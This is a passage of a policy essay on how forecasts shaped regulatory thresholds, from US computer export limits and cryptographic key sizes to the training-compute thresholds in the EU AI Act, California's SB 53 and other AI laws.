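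The forecast behind the last increase proved wrong within months. In December 2001 the president told Congress that servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors, rated at about 190,000 MTOPS, would be widely available early in 2002, and named ten manufacturers. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that auditors contacted all ten and found that only Unisys was making one by May 2002. The others planned to start in 2003 or later, or had no plans to, because they saw little software or demand for such a powerful server.

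The prediction came from the computer industry, which had asked for the higher limit. The regulator relied on the companies it regulated for its forecast, as with TEPCO's tsunami estimates, although here the companies gained from a high figure. The Commerce Department could have made its own assessment of foreign suppliers but told GAO it lacked the resources.

Waiting another year would have done exporters little harm. In 2001 the department received 16 licence applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved all but one. The harm from releasing the machines too early is unknown, because the government never did the security assessment that the law required. Without an estimate of that harm to compare with the harm to exporters, nobody could work out how cautious to be.

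The State Department defended the decision by arguing that clusters had made fast computing impossible to control. But the Defense Department had concluded in October 2001 that a cluster could not match a single fast machine, and American weapons laboratories had found clusters harder to run than to build. If State was right, that was a better reason to abolish the limit than to move it to 190,000. Clinton had called for an end to the controls in January 2001, but kept them because the 1998 act required them.

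### Replacing the unit

MTOPS depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and left out how quickly the processor could fetch data from memory and how well the parts of a machine were connected. Officials, company representatives and academics who met in December 1997 found that actual performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two, and they expected the gap to grow. The measure also failed for clusters, whose usefulness depends on the network between the machines.

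Even so, the unit stayed in use for another eight years. The 1998 act named it, so the Commerce Department argued that only a change in the law could replace it, and in May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the provisions. In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, adopted a replacement called "adjusted peak performance", which counts only additions and multiplications of long decimal numbers and weights types of processor differently. The United States put the new measure into its rules in April 2006 and was still using it in 2023, according to a notice in the Federal Register.

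Congress had taken the limit's numerical value from the 1996 rules, though officials couldn't explain that figure, and its unit of measurement from 1990. The unit was much harder to correct than the number, which a president could change by submitting a report and waiting out a delay.

### From attackers' computers to key lengths

An encryption key is a secret number, and each bit added to its length doubles the number of possibilities an attacker must try when guessing it. *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* (Arjen Lenstra and Eric Verheul, 2001) gives a method for calculating how long a key must be to stay safe until a chosen year.

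They began from the Data Encryption Standard (DES), an American cipher with a 56-bit key, and assumed that it was secure enough for business until 1982. They then assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, and that attackers' budgets double every ten years. An attacker therefore gains two-thirds of a doubling each year from better hardware and a tenth from more money, and the defender needs one more bit for each full doubling:

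bits needed in year y = 56 + (y − 1982) × (12/18 + 1/10)

For 2020 this gives 85.1 bits, which rounds up to 86. Someone who thought DES had been safe only until 1977 would add about four bits.

RSA, which protects much of the internet, needs longer keys because attackers can factor a large public number into two primes instead of guessing the key, and mathematicians keep finding better ways to factor. Lenstra and Verheul started from the effort spent on factoring a 512-bit number in 1999 and used a standard formula to estimate how that effort grows with the number's length. They also assumed that new mathematics would halve the work every 18 months.

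| Safe until | Symmetric key (such as DES) | RSA key |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 72 bits | 1,028 bits |
| 2010 | 78 | 1,369 |
| 2020 | 86 | 1,881 |
| 2030 | 93 | 2,493 |

The assumption about mathematics matters a great deal. Without it, the RSA key for 2020 would be about 1,380 bits long instead of 1,881.

For two decades that assumption looked too cautious. If we carry the same rates of progress in hardware and mathematics forward from the 1999 record, researchers should have factored a number of about 1,150 bits by early 2020. The public record in February 2020 was 829 bits. Faster hardware alone would give about 800, so the mathematics of factoring seems to have advanced much more slowly than Lenstra and Verheul assumed. (Public records depend on what academics can afford, and an intelligence agency may have done better in secret.)

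Lenstra and Verheul's caution had little downside for users. A longer key makes encryption somewhat slower, but a key that is too short can expose years of stored messages, which is a reason to choose a high quantile of the forecast of attackers' computing power. Government practice was less strict. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes American encryption standards, at first planned to retire 1,024-bit RSA keys at the end of 2010, eight years after Lenstra and Verheul's date, and then extended the deadline by three years.

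### Deadlines for a machine that doesn't exist yet

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could factor numbers efficiently. Longer RSA keys would give little protection against such a machine, so the important forecast is when someone will build one. NIST published its first post-quantum cryptography standards, which are meant to replace methods like RSA, in August 2024. In a draft plan that November, it proposed to discourage 2,048-bit RSA after 2030 and to disallow RSA and similar methods altogether after 2035.

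The Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body, regularly asks experts how likely a code-breaking quantum computer is. In its 2024 survey, 32 experts estimated the probability that, within ten years, there would be a quantum computer able to break 2,048-bit RSA in a day. Their average estimate was 19% using the low end of each answer and 34% using the high end.

We can use these figures to estimate how much worse finishing too late must be than finishing too early for the 2035 deadline to be right. Suppose each year too late does a fixed amount of harm, and each year too early does a different fixed amount. If the machine has a 19% chance of arriving before the deadline, the deadline is right when a year too late is about four times as bad as a year too early. If the chance is 34%, the deadline is right when a year too late is about twice as bad. Both ratios seem low for a bank or an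 army, though NIST also had to consider how fast agencies could change their equipment.

Messages that must stay secret for years need protection before a quantum computer can break today's encryption, because an attacker can record them now and read them once such a machine exists, a tactic called "harvest now, decrypt later". A message sent in 2030 that must stay secret for ten years is at risk from a machine built in 2038, even if everyone meets the 2035 deadline. The most sensitive American systems therefore have earlier deadlines. ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems* reports that new commercial equipment for these systems must support post-quantum methods from 2027, and that by 2030 agencies will phase out older systems that can't.

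Estimates of how large a quantum computer attackers would need have fallen. In 2012 researchers estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key would take about a billion qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå cut the estimate to 20 million qubits running for eight hours. In May 2025 Gidney, a researcher at Google, cut it to fewer than a million running for under a week.

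The 2025 estimate assumes the same hardware error rate and speed as the 2019 one. The size of quantum computer required fell twentyfold because of better arithmetic and more efficient error correction. If quantum computers doubled in size every two years, that reduction would bring the dangerous date forward by more than eight years, and even a perfect forecast of hardware growth would have missed it.

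### The December 2026 discoveries

Mathematical advances can also break a cryptographic method without a quantum computer. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, a candidate for NIST's post-quantum standards, in about an hour on a single processor core. AI systems have since begun to make such discoveries. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports that researchers used one of the company's models to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. They also found a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

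On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced a more serious discovery. While testing unreleased models, each company had independently found flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that the internet relies on. The flaws are in the mathematics, so they are as old as the methods. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their techniques. They told the US government first and do not consider the flaws an immediate threat to the public. NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected. Both companies had planned to move their own systems to those standards over several years and now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

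Three days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the most sensitive US government networks, had urged their operators to speed up the same change immediately. The agency called recent discoveries by AI companies a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*. But in a joint statement that day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. The two messages are compatible because military equipment can stay in service for decades and some of it is very hard to update.

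MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* links the NSA's call to a theoretical quantum attack that Anthropic had published on 30 November. The attack concerns the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards, though experts say it falls far short of breaking either. OpenAI and Anthropic say the government was also referring to their undisclosed findings, which are unrelated to that attack.

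The undisclosed weaknesses are the clearest example so far of a risk that hardware forecasts leave out. NIST's dates of 2030 and 2035 rest on expectations about quantum computers. Even if those expectations prove exactly right, the dates could be too late for the affected algorithms. Outsiders can't judge how late, because the companies haven't revealed how much work an attack would take.

Lenstra and Verheul's forecast included mathematical progress as a smooth trend. Factoring then progressed more slowly than the trend for twenty years, while SIKE went from apparently safe to useless in a single step. A larger safety margin helps when attacks gradually need less computing power. It gives little protection against the discovery of a shortcut, so users must be able to replace the method quickly. The NSA now asks buyers to choose equipment with enough spare processing power and memory to run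 new algorithms later.

### Why the export limit moved more often

| | Computer exports | Encryption |
|---|---|---|
| What officials forecast | Which computers would soon be too common to control | Attackers' computing power, and later the arrival of a quantum computer |
| Which error people feared | Industry feared a limit that was too low, and GAO one that was too high | A key that is too short or a deadline that is too late |
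| How often the number moved | Seven times from 1994 to 2002 | The retirement of 1,024-bit RSA slipped once, by three years |
| What the forecast missed | Clusters of ordinary computers | Sudden mathematical advances |

Officials had to change the export limit often because it followed the market, and they couldn't leave much room for growth. If computing power doubled every year, a limit meant to last five years would have started 32 times too high and exempted nearly every machine it was supposed to control. By contrast, a symmetric cipher can get the same margin from five extra bits of key length, which users would hardly notice.

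Encryption standards are harder to correct than export limits when a forecast fails. The president raised the export limit to 28,000 MTOPS with immediate effect, but replacing an encryption method means changing software and sometimes hardware in every system that uses it. Britain's cybersecurity agency, for example, has asked large organisations to have a plan for moving to post-quantum encryption by 2028 and to finish the move by 2035, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

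In both cases the hardware forecasts were fairly good, but new ways of using the hardware caused problems. Buyers could get around a limit on single machines by clustering them, and better algorithms reduced the computing power needed for a given weapons design or attack. The compute thresholds in AI laws are vulnerable to the same kind of change.

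## How were the compute thresholds in AI laws chosen?

Most AI laws that count training compute use one of two figures, 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Both date from 2023, when American and European officials were drafting their first rules for the most capable models, and later laws have largely copied them. The provisions that set these figures contain little explanation for them. The best clues are which models the provisions covered at the time and what they required of developers.

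### The American figure

In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the government about any model they trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies had to describe their training plans, explain how they protected the model's weights (the numbers it learns during training), and share the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

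The clause with these figures gives no reason for them. The order required the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions and update them regularly, and the two figures applied only until the Secretary defined those conditions. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Heim and Koessler infer the purpose of the order's thresholds from which models they covered. By July 2024 nobody had officially reported a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the main threshold applied only to future models. Researchers estimated that one existing biology model had passed the lower threshold of 10^23. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether the lower threshold makes sense, because there is little evidence on whether more compute reliably makes biological models more capable. Specialised biology tools also need only about a hundredth of the compute of a general model, so a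 threshold low enough to cover them could apply to many developers.

### The European figure

The EU's AI Act gives more of an explanation. It puts extra duties on models with "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. The aim is therefore to cover the leading models, though the article doesn't explain why its drafters chose 10^25 for this. In mid-2024 the threshold fitted the aim fairly well. One model available in the EU, Inflection-2, was officially above it, and researchers estimated that a few others were too, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra.

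The Act also limits the damage from a badly chosen threshold. A provider whose model crosses the threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but may seek an exemption by arguing that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25, using criteria that include the quality of its training data and its number of users. Designation is less dependable than the exemption, because the Commission first has to learn that the model exists, and below 10^25 there is no simple numerical rule for when developers must notify it.

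### Above the frontier or at it

In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that frontier models used 10^25 to 10^26 operations in training. The American threshold therefore covered only models above the frontier, while the European one also covered models at the frontier. Heim and Koessler describe a threshold of 10^24, which would also have covered models behind the frontier, as a very cautious approach.

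A government that sets the threshold at 10^26 should believe that no existing model is dangerous, even after developers improve it with fine-tuning and other techniques, which can add as much capability as 5 to 20 times more training compute. A government that sets it at 10^25 should believe that models like GPT-4 already need oversight. Heim and Koessler also suggest that regulators could lower the threshold by a factor of about ten, which is the difference between the two thresholds, in case developers later find better ways to improve a trained model.

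The difference could also come from judgments about how much worse it is to set a threshold too high than too low. Suppose, using invented figures, that a regulator's median estimate of the training compute at which models become dangerous is 10^27, and that the forecast follows a normal curve on a logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of one factor of ten. There is then a 16% chance that danger begins below 10^26 and about a 2% chance that it begins below 10^25. If losses are proportional to the error on that scale, a threshold of 10^26 minimizes the expected loss when setting it too high is about 5 times as bad as setting it too low, and 10^25 does so when it is about 43 times as bad.

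But the duties attached to each threshold are a reason for a higher threshold in the EU than in the United States. The American order only required reports, so covering a harmless model by mistake placed little burden on its developer. The EU requires developers to evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity, so the same mistake is a greater burden there. Yet the EU chose the lower threshold. The right to contest the presumption explains some of this, and European legislators may have been more worried about dangerous models. It seems more likely that both governments looked at the largest models of the day and decided whether to include them.

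### Should the EU figure go up or down?

Article 51 gives the Commission the job of amending the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art". It can do this by delegated act, a measure that the Commission adopts itself and that the European Parliament or the member states can block. The article names two developments to consider, "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency", but doesn't say which way either should move the number. Heim and Koessler work through these and several others:

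| Development | Reason to lower the threshold | Reason to raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | A given capability takes less compute | More small developers can train models above it |
| Cheaper computing | None | More small developers can afford to cross it |
| Evidence that covered models are safe | None | Regulators can concentrate on riskier models |
| More attackers, or abler ones | The same model can do more harm | None |
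| Better defences in society | None | The same model can do less harm |

Cheaper computing lets more companies build a model trained with 10^25 operations, but it doesn't make the model any more dangerous. Heim and Koessler suspect that the article's reference to hardware reflects a misunderstanding of this point. They also note that the article doesn't mention what they consider the most important reason to change the threshold, which is better knowledge of which models are risky.

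If the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities refers to the most advanced models at any given time, as Heim and Koessler argue, the threshold has to rise as those models are trained with more compute. Otherwise the law will presume that models several generations behind have leading capabilities.

France and Germany have pressed for a higher threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that they wanted to ease the burden on their own companies. That interest doesn't make their argument wrong, since a threshold that covers models far behind the frontier is too low under the Act's own definition. People without such an interest also supported a revision, including Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for warning about the dangers of AI. Bengio and other experts also wanted a procedure for rebutting the presumption,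 although the Act already allows providers to contest it.

One argument against raising the threshold is that a model with GPT-4's capabilities is no safer because better models now exist, although several years of experience with such models may show that the early fears were exaggerated. If legislators included GPT-4 because they thought it might be dangerous in itself, and not because it was the best model available, the threshold should stay the same or even fall as algorithms improve. The Act's definition supports the second explanation, but its purpose of controlling systemic risk fits the first better.

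The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025 and wanted to keep the matter separate from its wider simplification of digital rules. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the Commission still had not committed to an update in April 2026. The rules for these models were due to become enforceable that August, and observers expected tens of models to cross the 10^25 threshold within months. American officials similarly let the computer export limit become outdated in the late 1990s.

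### How California narrowed SB 53

California's first attempt at a law for frontier models, SB 1047, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, *SB 53* (2025), he objected to rules not informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He also objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

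Newsom then appointed a group of researchers, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. According to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*, they recommended considering a model's capabilities, level of risk and effects (measured, for example, by its number of commercial users) as well as compute. They also wanted thresholds that the state could update as the technology changed.

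The legislature wrote SB 53 to carry out those recommendations. Although Newsom had asked for an analysis of where AI was heading, the bill had the same compute threshold, 10^26 operations, as the one he had vetoed. Its phrase "integer or floating-point operations" is also in Biden's order, so its drafters very probably took the wording and the number from there.

The rest of the definition changed a good deal between July and September 2025:

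| | Bill in early July | Committee's July changes | Bill in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 |
| Yearly revenue | No test | Above $100 million | Above $500 million for the fullest duties |
| Independent audits | None | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Who could change the definition | Attorney General | Attorney General | Legislature, after a yearly report |

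From 2027, the Attorney General could have redefined "large developer" every year, after considering thresholds used elsewhere, whether a company could tell in advance that the law applied to it, and whether outsiders could check. But the definition could have covered only well-resourced companies at the frontier. If the Attorney General found that a smaller or less advanced developer might cause a catastrophe, they could only have sent the legislature a proposal. The power was therefore better suited to raising the compute threshold as models grew than to covering a small company with an unusually dangerous model.

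In September the legislature removed the power. According to the committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), this and the other cuts were meant to address opponents' concerns. Two technology industry groups opposed the bill outright, and the California Chamber of Commerce and two others opposed it unless it was amended. Anthropic supported it. Companies may have disliked the prospect of a new definition every year, even if the likely changes favoured them, because they would have had to plan around an unknown number.

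Bargaining explains these changes better than costs do, since opponents wanted both lighter duties and fewer companies covered. The amendments dropped the audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which made it less costly to cover a company by mistake. Under the critical-quantile formula, that should have led to wider coverage, but the legislature narrowed it by raising the revenue test fivefold.

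The revenue test also leaves a gap. A new company with billions of dollars from investors and no sales could train a model above 10^26 without having to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. It would only have to publish a short transparency report, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. In *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and require another law.

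### Why other states copied 10^26

New York adopted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that both laws set the threshold at 10^26 operations and describes California's law as a model for the Illinois one. Illinois also copied California's $500 million revenue test, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, but it requires the independent audits that California had dropped, starting in 2028. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, according to Tam's *United States*.

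Copying the threshold lets a developer whose models are available in all three states apply one compute test. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill partly because the three laws were starting to form a national framework, and France adopted a single warming trajectory for a similar reason. But the states' agreement is not independent evidence that 10^26 is the right number, because they all seem to have taken it, directly or through California, from a provisional figure in a revoked order.

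In 2023, no known model had reached the figure. By mid-2026 a handful had passed it, and analysts projected that about 30 would do so by 2027. In Heim and Koessler's terms, American law has shifted from covering models above the frontier to covering models at it, though no legislature decided to make that change.

A 2026 executive order from the Trump administration set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models but didn't specify a training compute threshold, leaving the director of the National Security Agency to choose one. That makes the threshold easy to change, but the public can't tell from the order which models the scheme covers.

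In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating large AI developers as companies, as American law does banks and insurers, instead of defining coverage by model. They argue that a system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around the model and the computing power used to run it, so a threshold based on training soon becomes outdated, and letting an agency update it may not solve the problem. SB 53 partly follows this approach by using revenue to decide which companies have the fullest duties, but a company must still cross the compute threshold first.

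### The dispute over Anthropic's bill

In June 2026, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* proposed federal rules for developers that train a model using more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would close the gap in California's law by covering rich companies with no sales. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

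In a short published explanation, the company says these thresholds are based on the current understanding of how much training a potentially dangerous model needs. It adds that this amount may fall over time, and that a test based on capabilities might then make sense. Its section on scope doesn't estimate the amount, so readers can't check whether 10^25 is a cautious reading of the evidence or a central one.

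In October, Politico reported that Anthropic had given members of Congress a draft bill. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson who said the bill represents the framework's proposals. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, also refers to the framework's revenue and spending tests when it explains who the rules would apply to.

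David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to President Trump, objected the day after Politico's report. He asked in a post whether 10^25 was still the frontier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He said some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but predicted that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Sacks raised the subject again on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports the argument that the threshold is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP of the leading models, and that large laboratories can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones.

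Sacks has an interest in the outcome, since venture capitalists make money from startups. In October 2025, soon after SB 53 became law, he was already accusing Anthropic of wanting to use regulation against smaller rivals, as The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes a September 2026 post in which Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI that they could slow down without government permission, and should stop asking for evaluators to police "competitors who aren't even at the frontier".

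Anthropic has interests too. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, it had been a public company for only two weeks when Amodei published that essay. Fixed compliance costs also hurt a large company less than a small one. Anthropic already has to follow California's law, which has a higher compute threshold, so a federal threshold of 10^25 would cover more of its competitors without changing its own status. The draft would also override some state laws. But the bill would subject Anthropic to outside evaluation and let a court halt its models, and a company seeking only an advantage over startups would have little need to propose those measures.

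Sacks's factor of 100 is plausible. Heim and Koessler report that training compute grows fourfold a year, a rate that would have raised the frontier 64-fold in the three years since late 2023. Crossing 10^25 is also no longer very expensive. It takes about 9 million hours on an A100 chip at full speed, which would cost $18 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. If the chips reach only 40% of full speed, the cost rises to about $45 million. Many startups can raise that much, so a law with no other test would soon cover plenty of them.

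But the framework also has financial tests, which exclude most startups. A company that trains a model for $45 million and earns $30 million a year from AI would be far below both thresholds. If its revenue doubled every year, it would pass $500 million after about four years. "Eventually" is therefore fair for the fastest-growing companies, though by then they could afford to comply. The framework would cover most of Silicon Valley only if Congress dropped the financial tests or an agency later lowered the thresholds.

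For the same reason, the choice between 10^25 and 10^26 may matter less than the argument suggests. Nearly any company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research could afford to train a model at either level. At the same assumed price and 40% of full speed, a run of 10^26 would cost about $450 million, and newer chips should bring that down. The lower threshold would add only companies that have large budgets but choose to train modest models. There are probably few of them, but some may be worth watching if better algorithms make modest models dangerous.

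Anthropic didn't address the compute threshold in its public reply to critics. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, answered four other criticisms in a statement quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. These were about overriding state laws, blocking models, how much harm would justify blocking one, and whether the company had learned from that summer's security incidents. A year earlier, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had said that simple rules with thresholds protecting startups could benefit everyone in the industry, which is the nearest thing to an answer on startups.

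Cimino did explain where another number in the bill came from. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Cimino said the company took this threshold directly from California law. California's bill had set the number of people at 100 in July 2025 and lowered it to 50 by September. Mowshowitz, who wants stricter rules, considers the threshold too high because it would not have covered a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Cimino agreed that it was probably time to re-evaluate it.

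A rival bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would reserve its full licensing scheme for companies with very high revenue and AI spending. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #179 Part 2* that one early objection was that a regulator could later change those thresholds. These critics prefer a fixed number that becomes outdated to one that an official can change, perhaps because they can plan around a fixed number. Opponents of SB 53 also objected to letting a regulator change its thresholds, and they prevailed.

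### California's November 2026 recommendations

California may soon reconsider who its rules cover. In September 2026 Governor Newsom ordered a study of stronger safeguards for large frontier developers, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared in November and recommends state safety standards, independent testing, and powers to shut down dangerous models in an emergency and to cap the use of AI to build more capable AI.

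Accounts of its scope differ. The Governor of California's press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says "all AI companies" must follow the baseline standards. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relies on the Anadolu news agency, says they would apply to major developers of advanced models. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that developers of large AI systems would have to show they can shut their models down.

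The narrower description fits the order that commissioned the study, and it is hard to see how the state could put every small company through independent testing at each stage of development. But if the press release is right, the 10^26 threshold would no longer determine which companies must meet the baseline standards, and California would go from covering a few companies to thousands. The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts on them.

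In a separate review, the Department of Technology must report to the legislature on whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The first report is due by 1 January 2027, with another due every year after that. The department has to consider changes in technology, the scientific literature and international standards. It can recommend a new compute figure, but only the legislature can adopt one.

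## What threshold does each forecast of AI compute and efficiency imply?

Forecasts of training compute and algorithmic efficiency imply moving a compute threshold in opposite directions. Developers keep making their largest training runs bigger, so more models exceed a fixed threshold such as 10^26 FLOP each year, which is a reason to raise it. Developers also keep improving algorithmic efficiency, the capability they get from a given amount of training compute. Models below the threshold can then become as capable as the ones it was written for, which is a reason to lower it.

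Suppose the threshold starts at 10^26, efficiency triples every year, and the largest training run grows fourfold every year. After three years:

- A capability that used to take 10^26 FLOP takes 10^26 / 3^3, or about 3.7 × 10^24.
- A threshold at the same distance from the largest run has risen to 10^26 × 4^3, or 6.4 × 10^27.

These two figures differ by a factor of about 1,700, and that factor grows twelvefold each year. As with the EU's figure, the choice between them depends on whether the law is meant to cover the leading models or every model above a fixed level of danger.

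Keeping the threshold at 10^26 FLOP fails both purposes. If the largest run used 10^26 FLOP when the law passed, a model that just crosses the threshold three years later uses 1/64 of the compute of the new largest run. But efficiency has improved 27-fold, so that model can do what would have taken 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP when the law passed. A rising number of covered models therefore doesn't show that the law has started to cover harmless ones. The newly covered models may be far behind the most capable models of their day and still be more capable than any the legislators had in mind.

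### How fast are the two rates?

Growth in training compute is better measured than growth in efficiency. *Trends in AI* (updated 5 November 2026), a dashboard from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, puts the growth in training compute for frontier language models at fivefold a year. A threshold that rose at the same rate would reach about 1.3 × 10^28 after three years.

The trend may not last that long. According to the same dashboard, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year. If the largest run kept growing fivefold a year, its share of the chip supply would double every year. Developers can train for longer or use their chips better, but both have limits, so annual growth of fourfold or less seems a safer assumption for a law that has to last.

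Estimates of efficiency vary much more. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, lists three similar ones. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold efficiency gain each year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that the annual gain was about fourfold. Gundlach and colleagues estimated about threefold for open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware.

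The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher figure. It measures how quickly the compute needed to match a capability falls once someone else has reached it. For each level of capability, the analysis fits a line through the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. The average across levels, using subjective weights, is a 60-fold improvement a year, though several individual levels gave 16- to 26-fold. A commenter on the forum LessWrong thought 60-fold was too high but threefold would be too low. Estimates based on pretraining, the main run in which a model learns from a large body of data, leave out later training and distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output.

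The rate could also be below threefold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains from 2017 to 2023 to two changes that help more at larger scale: the switch from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Compute budgets grew about fourfold a year over that period, so some of the apparently steady invention may have been the same few ideas producing larger gains as training runs grew. In that case, the compute needed for a fixed capability has fallen more slowly than the usual estimates suggest, and efficiency gains would slow if training runs stopped growing.

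The data don't yet show which efficiency forecast is right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models trained with similar compute and found gains of 0.1 to 1.6 units a year on its capability scale. It also warns that sparse data can easily mislead. For example, if a model needs only a fifth of the compute to match one released a month earlier, assuming the same saving every month gives an improvement of 5^12, or about 240 million-fold, in a year.

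| Assumed yearly change | What a 10^26 threshold becomes after three years |
|---|---|
| Largest run grows fivefold | 1.3 × 10^28 |
| Largest run grows fourfold | 6.4 × 10^27 |
| Efficiency improves threefold | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Efficiency improves 16-fold | 2.4 × 10^22 |
| Efficiency improves 60-fold | 4.6 × 10^20 |

If the 60-fold rate held for three years, a model that now takes 10^26 FLOP to train would take 4.6 × 10^20, which a single A100 chip at full speed can perform in less than three weeks. No threshold on training compute could work then, because anyone with one chip could train such a model. In *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) cites the whole range from threefold to 60-fold and expects compute-based rules to become infeasible at about that point.

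The 60-fold rate is unlikely to hold for dangerous capabilities, because it measures benchmark scores, and a small model may match a larger one's scores without matching its other abilities. But a regulator worried about followers needs to know how fast they can catch up, and the threefold rate is probably too slow an estimate. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* mentions the best-known case, DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 within months while using less training compute.

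### How many models will cross the thresholds?

The growth of training runs also determines how many models a regulator has to deal with. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast this number to 2028. They didn't extrapolate past counts directly. They forecast the total compute available and then worked out how many models of each size it would produce:

1. They assumed that the compute used for AI grows by about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of 3.4-fold, from another researcher's forecast, and 6.3-fold, from historical data, with three times as much weight on the lower figure.
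2. They assigned 40% of this compute to training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to experiments and to running finished models.
3. They assumed that the largest run of each year takes between 5% and 50% of the training compute.
4. They divided the training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. Models within a factor of ten of the largest get about 90%, and those in the next factor of ten about 9%.

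They ran this 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. The table gives the median total at the end of each year, with the 90% interval in brackets.

| End of | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

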